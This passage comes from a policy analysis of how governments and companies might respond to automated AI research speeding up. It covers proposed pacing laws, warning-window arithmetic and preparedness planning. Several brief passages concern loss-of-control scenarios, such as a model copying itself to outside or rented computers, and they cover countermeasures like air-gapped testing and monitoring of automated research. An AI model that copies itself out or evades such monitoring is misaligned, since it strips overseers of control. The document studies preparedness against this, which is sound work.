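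Europe took the longest to act. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added most of the rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking them a year later.

### Requests for slower progress

Much of what people described in 2026 as a response to AI acceleration was a request for others to act. The clearest example is the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. About 1,337 people had signed by the time Clark reproduced the letter in *Import AI 467*.

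The signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and chief scientists or co-founders from Google and OpenAI. They could slow down research at their own companies, but the letter explains that they asked the government instead because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls this a giant collective action problem. A company that acted on its own warning might fall behind, so even a prompt and accurate warning might not change what it does.

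Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed three steps. Companies would give evaluators access, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to the first. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed the call within two days, while policymakers' reactions were mixed. There has been a little progress on the third step, where Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

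His November essay asks Congress for a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and powers to pace the frontier. The speed limit is the wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. This is still only a request, and the only part in practice is the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted. If only one company waited 60 to 90 days, it could lose most of a few months' lead, which may be why Anthropic chose a shorter wait.

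Amodei suggests two ways for a government to slow AI down. It could limit the compute that companies use for AI research, or stop them from training and deploying new models until they have suitable safeguards. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their systems safer. The first may work better against a software-only acceleration, because researchers can improve algorithms for months between large training runs and could continue to do so during a pause on training.

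The proposal would let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause was justified. Congress would need to legislate only once. The government could then respond to each new warning with an order, as it did in June, but under a law written for the purpose.

The proposal has been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would end up writing its own rules (*AI leaders beg*, Axios, December 2026). Support is more likely in the House of Representatives, where Democrats won a majority in November and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had named AI regulation a top priority.

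The new Congress meets in January 2027. A bill introduced that month would take effect around the start of 2028 if it moved as fast as SB 53, or in November 2028 if it moved at the pace of the RAISE Act. The bill would also need the signature of a president whose administration prefers voluntary agreements, or enough votes to override a veto.

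## Adding up the estimate and finding what lengthens it

A new law takes a year or more, while an order under an existing law can take days. Whether either would come in time depends on how fast AI research accelerates and how late the warning arrives. Readers can work this out with their own numbers in five steps, shown here for the central case.

1. Choose the pace multiple that sets off the alarm (m) and the one that counts as runaway (M). Here they are 2 and 10.
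2. Choose the length of the first doubling of software efficiency and the acceleration exponent (ε), and calculate T, the time until growth would become infinite: 4.5 ÷ (1 − 2^−0.39) = 19 months.
3. Calculate the warning window, T × (1/m − 1/M): 19 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 7.6 months.
4. Subtract the time it takes to measure and report the change. For Anthropic's July models this was 113 days, or 3.7 months, which leaves 3.9 months.
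5. Subtract the response time. The result is the usable window, and if it is negative, the response comes too late.

The table repeats these steps for a slower and a faster acceleration, with three kinds of response: an order, a wait and a new law. The order takes 11 days, the upper limit for the Commerce Department's order in June 2026. The wait is the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law. Counting it as a response time assumes that evaluators examine the new model during the wait and officials decide at the end. The new law takes 12 months, as in California, or 22, as in New York.

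| ε | Window from 2x to 10x | Left after 113 days | Left after an order | Left after a 60 to 90 day wait | Left after a new law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27 months | 23 months | 23 months | 20 to 21 months | 1 to 11 months |
| 0.39 | 7.6 months | 3.9 months | 3.5 months | 1 to 2 months | 8 to 18 months too late |
| 1.0 | 3.6 months | nothing | 2 weeks too late | 2 to 3 months too late | 12 to 22 months too late |

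These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, not a forecast. The windows assume full automation, but the 113 days come from a company where people still did much of the research. A fully automated company might need only days to measure its own pace, or it might have more reason to hide that pace. The window could also be longer while people still do some of the work. It was about 12 months in the earlier example where a 1% gain in software adds only 0.9% to research labour.

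Cotra starts from the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic, so her extrapolation doesn't assume full automation. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Superintelligence is a different endpoint from a 10x pace, but her figure is much closer to the central case than to the 27 months in the top row.

In the central case, an order would take effect when the pace was about 3.5x. A decision at the end of the wait would come at 5x to 6.7x, which is in time by the definition used here but leaves little room for mistakes. A law would come in time only if the acceleration was slow, and a law passed at New York's speed would then have about a month to spare.

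The result also depends on how long the first doubling takes. If it takes 9.1 months, as one of the published estimates implies, and ε stays the same, 11.7 months would remain after the 113 days, almost enough to pass a law at California's speed. If it takes 3.6 months, 2.4 months would remain.

### Setting the alarm earlier

An alarm at 1.5x instead of 2x adds 3.2 months in the central case, so 7.1 months would remain after reporting instead of 3.9.

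The drawback is more false alarms. METR's main estimate for Anthropic was 1.9x, but Lorica notes that it could be as low as 1.1x, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. If the ratio stayed the same, a main estimate of 1.5x would have a low estimate of about 0.9x, which would mean progress had slowed. Even a real speed-up to 1.5x might come from hiring, or fade because ideas were getting harder to find.

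The harm from a false alarm depends on how people respond to it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses "if-then commitments", which are promises to take certain measures if a test gives a certain result. Until that happens, they require little beyond running the tests. A lower threshold is more likely to trigger the measures, so it makes sense to attach the less burdensome ones to it and keep the more burdensome ones for stronger evidence.

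For example, an investigation could start when the pace reaches 1.5x, and restrictions could be allowed at 2x. In the central case, the pace takes 3.2 months to rise from 1.5x to 2x, so a 113-day investigation would finish about two weeks after the pace reached 2x. Officials would then have nearly all of the 7.6 months to respond, and a false alarm at 1.5x would lead only to an investigation.

### Reporting faster

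Halving the reporting delay adds about 1.9 months of warning. In Anthropic's case, having evaluators already on site could have saved the 28 days before METR started work. To halve the delay, the investigation would also have had to take about 50 days instead of 78, with publication still taking a week.

A company can also start the assessment earlier. According to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), Amodei's proposed law would require one each time a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally. Evaluators would then have some of the data before the model changed the pace of research.

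But evidence that is quicker to gather is often weaker, like the staff survey that METR criticised. An evaluator who cuts the work from 78 days to 50 will probably have to skip some checks.

Early reports can avoid some of this loss by giving a range instead of a verdict. Anthropic could have done this in August without more research by publishing the doubts it had included in the private version of its report.

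Setting the alarm at 1.5x and halving the reporting delay would together leave 8.9 months of warning in the central case. That is more than twice as long as before, but still three months too short to pass a law at California's speed. With ε at 1.0, the same two changes would leave about three months instead of none, which is enough for an order and barely enough for a decision after a 90-day wait.

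### Limiting how fast capability may rise

A limit on progress would make the window longer, unlike the other changes, which make better use of a fixed window. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period. Suppose a regulator let the pace double at most once a year. Going from 2x to 10x takes 2.3 doublings, so the window would last 28 months instead of 7.6.

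Enforcing such a limit would require an agreed measure of the pace. A company whose pace was 1.1x in one analysis and 2.9x in another could dispute almost any finding against it.

A waiting period is easier to check, because an inspector mainly needs to know when training ended and what the model has worked on since. In the earlier version of the central case, a new model arrives every three months and the pace passes 10x after nine months. If every new model had to wait 90 days before helping with research once the pace passed 2x, and researchers used the previous model in the meantime, the pace would pass 10x after 15 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would add only about two weeks.

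Amodei may lengthen Anthropic's wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh notes that Anthropic still allows safety and security work with a new model during the wait. This exception is useful because it gives that work a two-week head start on each model. It also creates a loophole, since work that makes a model more reliable can also make it more capable.

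| Change in the central case | Gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 1.5x instead of 2x | 3.2 months | More false alarms |
| Reporting delay halved | 1.9 months | Less certain findings |
| 90-day wait for each new model | About 6 months | Slower progress, and rivals may not wait |
| Pace may double at most once a year | About 20 months | As above, and hard to measure |
| Law passed before the alarm, then used by order | Up to 11.6 months of response time | Rules may fit badly |

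Slower progress also delays benefits, which Chan and colleagues expect to include medical cures. Without a limit, software would make about 31 months of progress at the earlier pace during the 7.6 months between 2x and 10x. If the pace could only double once a year, it would make about 19 months of progress in the same time. People waiting for a treatment that depended on better AI would by then be behind by about a year of progress at the earlier pace, and the gap would keep growing.

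A country that limits AI development also has to consider what other countries will do. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A 90-day wait that added six months to the window might use up most of that lead, and a limit that added 20 months would use up all of it unless China slowed down too. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare ways to verify compliance with agreements. A stronger limit would also give officials more power to favour one company over the others.

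### Preparing the response beforehand

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their measures before the evidence arrives, and the central case gives a rough idea of how much time this could save. A legislature that starts work when it gets the warning, and moves as fast as California's did, finishes eight months after the pace reaches 10x. If it has already passed a law that lets an agency act on the evidence, and the agency needs 11 days, the response comes three and a half months before the pace reaches 10x.

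Those 11 days are probably too few for a careful decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast, in which case the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course. Preparation also leaves more time to think, because officials who have already argued over what to do at 2x will have less to settle when the report arrives.

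Chan and colleagues' list of powers includes requiring companies to meet safety conditions, such as close monitoring of automated research, before they continue to develop or deploy a system. Governments could also work out with data centre operators how to pause particular AI research workloads. Unlike a pause on training, pausing these workloads could also stop smaller experiments. For certain tests, companies might have to use networks with no outside connection, so that a model couldn't copy itself elsewhere.

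Chan and colleagues also want emergency plans and war games to prepare for situations such as mass job losses, international instability and a loss of control over AI. They add that some safeguards against the misuse of very advanced AI can take years to establish, which is longer than any window in the table except perhaps the longest.

When officials have to use a power meant for something else, the result can be a measure like the export order of June 2026, which barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Chen 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Anthropic complied while disputing the government's reasons, and the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

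Because the order included employees, it affected the company's own work. But it applied to people based on their nationality rather than what they were doing with the models, so its terms allowed American researchers to keep using both models to build better ones. An order meant to slow automated research would have to cover that research regardless of who was doing it.

Companies can prepare too. In June, Anthropic called on AI developers, itself included, to get ready for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their own successors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. Terms should be easier to agree on before anyone knows who will be ahead, because each company can still imagine benefiting from the others' restraint.

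### When early rules fit badly

The main objection to early rules is that the people writing them have to guess what the rules will be for. An influenza pandemic was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans didn't allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, as happened with COVID-19. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* to argue that preparations for one scenario seldom work well in another. They also point out that disagreement over whether a threshold has been crossed can block action. If a law set its trigger at exactly 2x, people could end up repeating in court the argument they had over 1.97x in 2026.

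In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock acknowledge that prediction is difficult. They note that forecasters expected solar power to level off for more than a decade, while it kept growing by about 25% a year. Some people conclude from this difficulty that governments should hold back. The essay describes the view of the libertarian writer Adam Thierer, who favours "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself.

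Winter and Bullock draw a different conclusion. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the institutions and sources of information they may need later. If governments wait until the risks are unmistakable, they argue, the time for a proportionate response will probably have passed. (Winter is also an author of Chan and colleagues' paper, so the two works are not independent support for preparing early.)

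The calculation supports this view if the acceleration is similar to the central case. The support is weaker if ε is near 0.1, because legislators would then have 23 months after the report and could base a law on much better evidence. But they can't count on having that long, since ε could rise during those months.

Mengesha and colleagues propose planning around what a government must be able to do, regardless of which crisis occurs. For example, officials can decide today who would detect an unreleased model copying itself to rented computers, which agency would be in charge and what legal power would let that agency shut the computers down, all without forecasting when this will happen.

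They tried the method on four kinds of threat, including loss of control, and rated 13 of 65 government abilities against a range of scenarios. Most of the abilities could not be used in time without preparation. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. But when the researchers counted only actions that would stop a crisis outright, containing deployed models came first and mobilising institutions fell close to the bottom. Each result rests on at most two ratings, so the ranking could easily change, but it suggests that good coordination cannot replace the ability to stop a crisis.

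China already has a general plan of this kind. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a law that divides every emergency into four phases: preparedness, early warning, response and recovery. The authorities have used it for natural disasters and disease outbreaks, and a Chinese standards committee has adopted a similar framework for AI. Such a plan assigns responsibility without predicting the emergency, but it doesn't specify which measurement should count as an early warning of accelerating research.

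Lawmakers could settle in law who decides, what data companies must hand over and how a company can appeal, but let an agency revise the threshold for that measurement as measurements improve. The agency would need people who understand the measurements, and governments can't hire them in 11 days. Bullock (2026) recommends that the US and the European Union make it easier to recruit and keep such staff, and points to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has ten times the funding of its American counterpart.
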